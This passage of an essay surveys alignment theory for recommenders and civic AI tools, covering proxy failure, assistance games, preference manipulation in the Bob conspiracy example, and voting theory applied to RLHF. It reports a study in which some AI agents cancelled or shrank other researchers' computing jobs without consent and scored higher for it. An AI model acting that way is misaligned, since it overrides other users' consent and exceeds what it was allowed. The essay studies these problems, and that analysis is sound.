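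Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to the impulsive side and the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. The reflective side gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The user also gives up *W* for every item, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

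A session has two phases. The reflective side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* on each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which costs *W* and brings no benefit. So

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and won't if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

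| Moreishness *p* | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to get the longest sessions will stop at 20 items, where the user gets no net benefit. If it goes any further, its most engaged user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length always leaves the user with no net benefit when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change.

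Now suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that *q* rises to 0.95 while *p* stays at 0. The expected session is again 20 items, but the benefit is 20. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish these two cases, nor could a well-meaning outsider whose browser plugin re-ranked the feed using the same data. In mixed cases, moreish content is also more valuable, and longer sessions are a good sign up to a point and a bad sign after it.

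Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's preferences when they calculate benefit, and they are open about treating these as the person's actual preferences. That seems right for someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app, but less obviously right for someone who resolves to read transport plans, watches comedians instead, and has a nice evening. A designer who gave some weight to impulsive enjoyment would choose a different feed, and no one could show from session lengths that this was a mistake.

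### What happens to the things a formula leaves out

Even if the designer solves the inference problem and knows exactly how much the user values everything in the formula, the formula will still be incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to people who write contracts, who can't foresee every situation and would find it too expensive to cover them all. The paper concludes that designers should expect a gap between the formula and what people want, and plan for it.

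Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much harm the gap can do. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so she can't have as much as she likes of everything. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that the system will eventually make her worse off than any level you care to name, if these conditions hold:

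- Lowering any attribute always frees resources for raising another.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for her, typically because gains shrink as costs grow.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The system pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the formula.

The result holds for every incomplete proxy that rewards more of each attribute it includes, so choosing the best few attributes doesn't avoid it.

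Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. The person's total benefit is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they put those two in the proxy.

We can follow one possible path. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement quality at the expense of the other two. At first this helps, and when all four scores reach 5 the total is 20, which is the best possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is now about 14.1, which is worse than at the start, although the proxy has risen at every step.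 (The loss stops there because a negative score has a positive square and uses up resources again. Unlimited losses need the first condition in the list to hold all the way down.)

Real feeds don't meet the last condition exactly, since engineers change the weights and unhappy users leave. A voting questionnaire that someone fills in once is even further from meeting it. The theorem is best read as a warning about strongly optimising a fixed formula over a long time.

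Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute, which works in the model but is hard to do when nobody has a list of what was omitted. The other is to let the person keep revising the proxy. If the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, she can include the attributes she currently cares about most, let it run for a while, and then choose again. Each round leaves her better off until the attributes matter about equally to her. In a commercial feed, though, a product manager usually revises the proxy, and may see revenue figures every morning but never a measure of community well-being.

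A proxy can also fail because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward an intermediate step as well as the final goal. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward followed by a very long wait, while staying at the intermediate step brings a small reward repeatedly. Suppose winning a campaign earns 100 points and a new campaign can start only after 1,000 days, while each day of collecting signatures earns 5 points. Winning then averages about 0.1 points a day. A tool using this formula would score highest by keeping the campaigner collecting signatures forever, even though its designer rewarded signatures only to help her win.

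### Assistance games

In all these failures, the system acts as if its formula fully described the user. An assistance game removes that assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a system play a game in which both receive the person's payoff. Only the person knows what she wants. The system starts with a probability for each goal she might have and updates these probabilities as she makes requests, answers questions and corrects it.

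Suppose a campaigner types "help me with the new road". The system assigns a 70% probability to her wanting to stop the road and 30% to her wanting a different route. Helping with the right goal is worth 10 to her, and helping with the wrong one is worth −20. Acting on the likelier goal has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If asking her uses time and patience worth 1 to her, then asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the system asks. It would act without asking only if the likelier goal had a probability above about 97%.

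A system with a fixed formula has no reason to ask the user what she wants, because her answer can't change its objective. It also has no reason to allow itself to be switched off, since that lowers its score. In an assistance game, the system treats the user's attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want. This is an improvement, and a closer fit than any fixed proxy to the idea of serving users without judging them.

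But the system still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a user wanting more political arguments in her feed and wanting fewer, and then she watches one. The conclusion it should draw about her goal depends on that model.

| Assumed chance of watching if she wants more | Assumed chance if she wants fewer | New probability that she wants more |
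|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The last row describes people who binge when they are trying to cut down. Depending on the model of behaviour, the same click raises, lowers or doesn't change the probability the system assigns to her wanting arguments. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and uncertainty about goals doesn't solve it. If the system also assigns probabilities to different models of behaviour, somebody has to choose the starting probabilities. And if the starting list leaves out a goal, no amount of evidence will add it.

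Assistance games also usually assume that the person's goal stays the same while the system learns about it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that cooperative learning under uncertainty, like most other approaches, treats human preferences as a single objective whose authority doesn't change over time.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The assumption that a user's goal is fixed is doubtful for systems people use every day. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that a user's next request to a chatbot may partly reflect the chatbot's earlier replies. A system that treats each request as fresh evidence of what the user wants may therefore be measuring its own influence.

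Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of "cognitive states", which cover anything in the person's mind that affects how she rates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can rate the same event differently in different cognitive states. The system's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another. If no policy is best according to every one of these reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

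In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracies, and rates being shown one at −100 and the system doing nothing at +10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that moment. This is close to what a recommender does when it learns to maximise engagement over time. Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H*, while showing conspiracies at every step scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1).

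| Steps the system plans for | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At three steps, the best policy changes from doing nothing to exposing Bob to conspiracy content. Compared with doing nothing, the first exposure loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so two later exposures more than make up for the first. The gains come from the higher ratings Bob gives once he believes in conspiracies. The formula has no term for conspiracies, and nobody at the company needs to want him to believe in them.

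Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy under it makes the person's wants develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They prove a general version of Bob's case, in which a person has two possible cognitive states and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the changed person gives higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them.

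Suppose a civic advice assistant aims to maximise a campaigner's satisfaction over the next two years, and she wants to stop a road that the council is determined to build. Beating the council would be difficult, but persuading her that the road isn't so bad may be easy and would leave her fully satisfied. The assistant's objective therefore favours goals that are easy to satisfy, even though the assistant never judges hers.

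No single planning horizon is safe for both Bob's case and another of the paper's examples, in which clickbait gets a good rating now but makes the user disillusioned with all later recommendations. A shorter horizon protects Bob because it removes kinds of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for influence to benefit the system. But a system that looks only one step ahead misses the later harm and chooses the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

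### Eight answers to the question of which Bob counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, Bob starts out disliking conspiracies, and the system plans for at least three steps under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What happens to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings by the person at each moment | Sees conspiracies | Makes it worthwhile to change people into versions that are easier to please |
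| Final reward | Ratings of the whole history by the person at the end | Sees conspiracies | Ignores every earlier objection, so almost any influence can pay off |
| Initial reward | Ratings by the person at the start | Left alone | Locks in old views, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the versions who would have existed without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people develop better wants, and can still cause bad influence |
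| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, with no change allowed in how wants would naturally develop | Left alone | May rule out nearly everything useful |
| Myopic reward | The next rating only | Left alone | Misses delayed harm such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Requires the designer to judge which version is right |
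| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible version rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Left alone | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

The flaw in using initial ratings is that the system can have a reason to change a person's wants, even though it ignores the new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that goes by his initial ratings pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step −10.

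ParetoUD (“UD” stands for “unambiguously desirable”) is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise, with or without the system's influence, rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the permitted policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Over ten steps, natural Bob rates doing nothing at 100 and constant conspiracies at −1,000, so the conspiracies fail the test.

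The same test also blocks changes that many people would welcome. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same payoffs as Bob. Under ParetoUD, the trainer doesn't nudge her. Maximizing real-time reward would get her to exercise, but it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

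I find this comparison more troubling than Bob's case alone, because any objective that uses only the payoffs has to treat Bob and Diana alike. A designer who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the feed should leave Bob alone needs a reason that isn't in the payoffs, such as a view about exercise and conspiracy theories.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the numbers are wrong, and that natural Bob should rate becoming a conspiracy theorist at −10,000 if it is really so bad. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the two Bobs could keep answering each other with more extreme numbers forever. Adding up the ratings also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

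The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems face such a choice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows all the person's possible wants and how they change. This strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

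### Capping the influence

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. Their "bounded influence" rule compares what a person would want at each time with the system and what she would want under a baseline policy. The distance between the two is the gap at that time. The rule has two parts:

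sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ *B*

gap at each time ≤ *δ*

Here *B* is a total budget and *δ* is a cap on each step. The system may do its best for the user within these limits and several others that Kanwal and Tran propose.

They intend the cap on each step to limit the speed of change, but it doesn't quite do this, because the gap measures how far the person is from the baseline at that time, not how fast she got there. A system could move her by the full *δ* in one day and hold her there until the budget ran out. The formula also compares average wants, so pushes to the left and to the right can cancel out, as they can when a model is trained to have no effect on opinion. A better formula could fix both faults.

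Choosing the baseline is a harder problem, because the same advice can pass or fail depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a voter's support for a ballot measure starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without an AI tool, campaign adverts would raise it to 70. With the tool, which explains what the measure would cost, her support ends up at 52. If she had read an official leaflet instead, it would have ended up at 53. If the rule allows a gap of at most 5 points from the baseline, the tool breaks it when the baseline is no tool, because the gap is 18, but complies when the baseline is the leaflet, because the gap is 1.

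For a feed, "doing nothing" needs a definition, since a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the inactive policy because a site ranked by upvotes would show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They deliberately leave the baseline, budget and cap open, and describe them as choices that reflect both evidence and values.

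They also accept that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. That is sensible, but somebody then has to decide which paths are harmful, which means judging users' goals.

Like training for zero effect, a cap can keep true information from people. Kanwal and Tran's separate accuracy rule only requires that the system not make a user's factual errors worse. A system can satisfy both rules without telling users what a measure would cost.

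Like silence, a cap favours whichever side is already ahead, because the other side has more minds to change. This bias may still be worth accepting to stop a company from moving millions of people in a direction they never chose.

It matters who sets the cap on how far a system may change its users' minds. A company knows the most about its own system but may earn more from a looser cap. A government could set one cap for everybody, but politicians would then be deciding how far software may change voters' opinions of them. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A short voting questionnaire would then avoid most of this problem, which would mainly concern the largest feeds and assistants.

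Letting each user set her own cap is probably the most respectful option for many purposes, but it leaves open whether she can change the cap later. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If Alice can change her cap whenever she likes, it won't protect her from a system that has already changed her mind. Preventing her from changing it means the assistant has to follow her earlier request over her current one.

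## Formal theory of serving many people whose goals conflict

Even a system that understood each user perfectly would have to serve users who want opposite things. A tool that helps rival campaigners separately also affects the contest between them, and economists have models of how contests turn out. A chatbot trained on thousands of people's judgements has to combine them, much as an election combines votes, so voting theory applies to it.

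### Equal help in an unequal contest

Two groups disagree about a new road. Its supporters can spend 1,000 hours campaigning and its opponents can spend 100. A civic tool offers both groups the same help with letters and meetings, which doubles the value of every hour.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for the chance of winning a contest, such as an election campaign, a lawsuit or a battle. If *S* is the supporters' effort and *O* is the opponents' effort, the opponents' chance of winning in the simplest versions is

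ratio form: *O* / (*S* + *O*)

difference form: 1 / (1 + e^(*k* × (*S* − *O*)))

where *k* sets how much each extra hour matters.

In the ratio form, the opponents' chance starts at 100/1,100, or 9.1%, and doubling both efforts leaves it unchanged at 200/2,200. In the difference form, doubling increases the supporters' lead from 900 hours to 1,800. If we choose *k* so that the opponents again start at 9.1%, the odds against them rise from 10:1 to 100:1, and their chance falls to 1%.

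The table adds some less tidy cases.

| What the tool does | Supporters' effective hours | Opponents' effective hours | Opponents' chance, ratio form | Opponents' chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Doubles every hour | 2,000 | 200 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Doubles 80% of the supporters' hours and 20% of the opponents' | 1,800 | 120 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Raises skilled supporters' hours by a fifth and triples novice opponents' | 1,200 | 300 | 20.0% | 9.1% |
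| Adds 100 hours to each side | 1,100 | 200 | 15.4% | 9.1% |

The third row is what we might expect if the supporters have paid staff who hear about new software first. The opponents now lose ground even in the ratio form, although the tool is open to everyone. The fourth row shows the reverse case, where the tool mostly helps beginners. Hirshleifer allows for such differences in skill by giving each side's effort its own "effectiveness coefficient", but leaves these coefficients out of the calculations.

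"Equal help" could mean multiplying everyone's hours by the same number or giving each side the same number of extra hours. The first is neutral in the ratio form and the second in the difference form. No tool that adds to either side's hours can be neutral in both forms, because the supporters would need to have both ten times the opponents' hours and exactly 900 more, which is true only of the original 1,000 and 100.

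We can't tell from theory which formula is right. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya distinguish four ways to derive contest formulas and report that all four can produce the family that includes the ratio form. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, reply in effect that the difference form may be equally plausible, depending on the application. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit contests with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference form to fit contests where information is poor or the winning side gets tired and distracted.

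The rules of the decision probably matter too. If the council hears ten speakers drawn at random from everyone who signs up, each side's share of the speeches depends on the ratio between the two sides. In a referendum, if each hour of work brings one more voter to the polls and nobody knows how the other residents will split, the lead in hours affects each side's chance of winning. So the same tool could be neutral in effect at the public meeting but favour the road's supporters in the referendum.

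People may also change how hard they work. In one of Hirshleifer's examples using the difference form, winning is worth 400 units of effort to one side and 100 to the other. The keener side puts in about 66 units and wins 93% of the time, while the other side puts in none. Suppose a tool had doubled the effectiveness of both sides' effort to reach this point. By the same formulas, the other side would still have put in nothing before the tool arrived, but the keener side would have put in about 88 units and won only 85% of the time. The tool therefore benefits only the side that was already trying, which now wins more often with less effort.

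### When everyone has their own agent

These formulas assume that whatever one side gains, the other loses. When users have separate helpers, the whole group can also end up worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents in four simulated settings where people shared something scarce. In one, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.

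Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, each serving one researcher and able to message the others, achieved 30% of the value of the best possible schedule. A single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. Agents running on some other models cancelled or shrank colleagues' jobs without consent several times per run, and those runs usually scored higher than comparable runs where this didn't happen.

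In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

The single agent did well with the computing budget partly because it could put some people's jobs ahead of others'. Paliskara and colleagues had assigned each job a priority, so there was a correct order. Nobody has assigned priorities to the goals of the two sides in the road dispute, so a single system that served everyone involved would need a rule for combining what they want.

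### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every such rule has a serious defect. Suppose a rule takes each person's ranking of three or more options and produces a ranking for the group. We might want it to meet four conditions:

- It works for any rankings people submit, and always produces a consistent order.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
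- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others.

People often overstate what Arrow's theorem means for AI. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses it only as "conceptual motivation", because Arrow's conditions concern rankings of separate options while AI training fits continuous scores. The theorem means that anyone who designs a rule must give something up, and people can reasonably disagree about what. It doesn't mean that all rules are equally bad or that groups never agree.

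### How training on feedback counts votes

Most developers of chatbots have already chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" uses the comparisons to learn a score for each answer. The chatbot then learns to give high-scoring answers. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

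e^score(*a*) / (e^score(*a*) + e^score(*b*))

and finds the scores that best fit the data. The reward model doesn't know who made each comparison, so it has to fit one set of scores to people who disagree.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. The rankings match because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equal its actual win rate. Answers that win more of their comparisons therefore get higher scores, and counting those wins is equivalent to counting Borda points.

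Suppose five people are training a chatbot to advise on a dangerous junction. The options are closing it to through traffic (A), installing traffic lights (B) and putting up a warning sign (C). Three of the people are residents, who rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two are drivers, who rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Points from three residents | Points from two drivers | Total |
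|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the junction | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: traffic lights | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C: warning sign | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people put A first, so A would beat either rival by three votes to two. But B, traffic lights, wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, so a chatbot trained on these people's comparisons will recommend B.

This isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks traffic lights last and two of the five people strongly oppose closing the junction. Whether a majority's first choice should beat an option everyone can accept is an old political dispute, and here the formula used to fit the scores determines the answer.

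The warning sign affects which option wins, even though it can't win itself because all five people prefer traffic lights to it. Without the sign, A would beat B by three to two. The result would be the same if option C were a slightly worse set of traffic lights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the faults that training inherits from the Borda count. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore change which one wins without changing anyone's preferences.

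The residents could also get their first choice by lying. If they claimed to rank the options A, C, B, the totals would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

### Where the Borda result stops

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training has sparse data and a constrained model, which can change the result. For example, if nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the scores will mostly reflect that comparison and A will rank first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the method does follow majority preferences if a single evaluator labels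 each comparison. In that case, no pair has conflicting labels.

A constrained model can also rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, which a true Borda count never does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and co-authors that this can happen with reward models that score answers by adding up a fixed list of features.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its raters come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these raters make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 20. Including it is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per student, but raters choose the answer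 without it in 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They don't claim that counting strength of feeling is always better, since a system that counts it might cater to whoever has the most extreme views. They also show that the standard method ranks answers by average benefit when disagreement behaves like random noise that is the same for every answer. That assumption may fit raters judging the clarity of a recipe, but it doesn't fit residents and drivers, who disagree for lasting reasons.

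Their own remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that designers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy at judging helpfulness. This gives great weight to the raters who like an answer least, which seems sensible for dangerous requests but would make it very hard to recommend anything about the junction.

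Other formulas correspond to other voting rules. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Under that rule, the junction would be closed. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately instead of accepting whatever their training formula implies. The result still wouldn't be neutral, but the residents and drivers would at least know which rule produced it.

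### Serving the user or serving society

Everyone in the junction example has a goal that most people would accept, but some users want to harm others, and a system that never judges goals will help them too.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which an AI system can be "aligned". A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ when the system has externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated.

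In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he doesn't mind, it has achieved the goal he gave it but failed at social alignment. The feed may be the same in both cases. When the user of a civic tool sets its goal, she is in Mark's position.

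Full social alignment would require society to have a complete ranking of outcomes, and Arrow's theorem makes that unlikely. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system respect choices society broadly agrees on, such as saving lives. Elsewhere, society may agree that operators should be free to choose. For example, a company's AI can be socially aligned while taking customers from competitors, because society allows competition. By the same reasoning, a tool can help the road's supporters win even though the opponents will be miserable.

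This standard is reasonable, but it still involves value judgements. Korinek and Balwit accept "near-universal" agreement, so somebody has to decide how many dissenters it takes to reopen a question. They also discuss agreement within clubs, companies, countries and humanity as a whole, so somebody has to decide which group's agreement counts. A goal that everyone in a town supports may appal the rest of the country.

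### Should the law set the limits?

A defender of the tool that never judges can say that limits on harmful goals are a job for the law:

1. Any limit on people's goals imposes some people's values on others.
2. Legislators answer to voters and courts hear appeals, while a company's product team does neither.
3. So the law should set the limits, and the tool should help with anything lawful.

Korinek and Balwit describe how society's existing restraints on people and companies extend to the machines they use. For example, a civilian may not kill someone, and so may not program a robot to do it.

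The defence is persuasive for ordinary politics, but it is weaker when the tool changes what people can do. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When following someone took a team, governments watched only valuable targets, and laws against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI reduced the labour surveillance required, and new limits became necessary. Something similar could happen to public consultations. A council may never have limited how many letters one person can send, because writing a letter took an evening. If a tool can write 5,000 different objections in an afternoon, one user could drown out the rest of the neighbourhood without breaking any rule.

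The defender can answer that the council should change its rules. Korinek and Balwit also want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, particularly where operators can't be relied on to follow them. They note that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the decisions of individual loan officers. Public rules keep the choice with the public, but they take time to make, and until then the company has to decide whether its tool will write the 5,000 letters.

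Relying on the law to decide which goals to support also means taking a side. A tool that helps with all lawful goals and no unlawful ones will help the road's builders apply for an order to clear the site, and refuse to help an opponent who plans to sit in front of the bulldozer. This isn't neutral between the builders and someone who believes the law is unjust, even though many people would think it is right.

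### Norms that fit the system's role

Several researchers think satisfying preferences is the wrong aim. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, by admitting when it is unsure what someone wants, leaving hard choices to that person, and respecting other people. It might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and might refuse to harm anyone directly.

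Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of why counting preferences isn't enough. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The developer then knows what users would enjoy, but not whether copying the stories is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. For judgements about harmful content, they suggest giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer the harm.

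These value choices are explicit. Under the proposal, limits on harming others come before what the user wants, and fair agreement should settle the norms. The proposal doesn't specify who counts as affected or where the bargaining starts. If the road's supporters and opponents negotiate on the assumption that the road will go ahead, the opponents have much less to bargain with. When actual agreement is impossible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would often use norms that people would hypothetically accept, so a designer has to guess what those are.

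The role itself is also a choice. A civic tool could be modelled on a good campaign manager, who tries to win, or on a good librarian, who gives both sides the same books. Whoever picks the role settles much of the question of neutrality before any negotiation over the role's norms begins.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem lies in how systems represent values. A ranking of preferences doesn't show which ones are a person's deepest commitments and which come from an addiction or a passing fad. Written principles aren't much better, because they can leave the right action unclear. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the system should provide them, refuse, or explain the underlying ideas.

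As an alternative, they propose "thick models of value", which specify what a value is and how it relates to other values. One version counts something as a value only if people use it as a criterion when choosing and it isn't merely a means to something else. Acquiring wealth wouldn't qualify. Its developers had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews focused on the qualities people wanted in a reply, such as kindness or support, rather than on slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

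Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they are "taking a stance" on what counts as a value. They compare the stance to a grammar, which limits how people express themselves without dictating what they say.

The comparison obscures a choice, though, because limits on the form of values can exclude some of them altogether. For some believers, following biblical teachings is a commitment in its own right, not a stand-in for another value such as kindness. If the system keeps asking what lies behind that commitment and records "compassion", it has replaced their value with one that secular users find easier to share.

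Political goals have the same problem. Stopping the road is usually a means to something else, such as quiet streets, so a system that serves the underlying goal might recommend noise barriers instead. That could be excellent advice, or it could be what the road's builders want. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Even if it succeeds, people with the same values can still want different uses for the same land.

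### A separate model of each user

Gârbacea takes almost the opposite approach and argues that systems should avoid combining people's preferences wherever possible. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Learning each person's preferences separately would give the 40% what they want without making the answers worse for the 60%. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

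Averaging may also make people more alike. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models was associated with nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

This is a strong case for personalising style, but it doesn't settle the junction dispute, because all five people will have to live with the same decision whatever the tone of their advice. A separate model for each user would help the residents argue for closing the junction and the drivers argue against it, which brings back the contest between unequal groups. Each model would also have to account for its own influence on what its user wants.

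Gârbacea sets some explicit limits on personalisation. Systems may freely personalise things that mainly affect the user, such as tone and level of detail. Topics that involve values need safeguards, including user control and protection against reinforcing bias. Factual accuracy and protection of third parties must be the same for every user. Gârbacea also wants systems to show people diverse viewpoints, and says a transparent and contestable process should set the limits.

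In politics, effects on the user are hard to separate from effects on others, because what one person comes to believe affects how she votes. Emphasis, which Gârbacea lists with style and tone among the things that mainly affect the user, can therefore affect other people too. An answer about the junction can begin with the number of people injured there or with the longer drive to the hospital if the junction closes. Both versions could contain the same accurate facts, but a system that learned which opening each user liked could leave the residents and the drivers disagreeing more than before.

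## Field experiments on feeds that optimise for engagement or something else

Large social networks already learn what each user responds to. Leaked documents record how Facebook's staff decided what its feed should optimise for, and researchers have since run experiments on several networks to test how changes in ranking affect users.

### How Facebook set its weights in 2018

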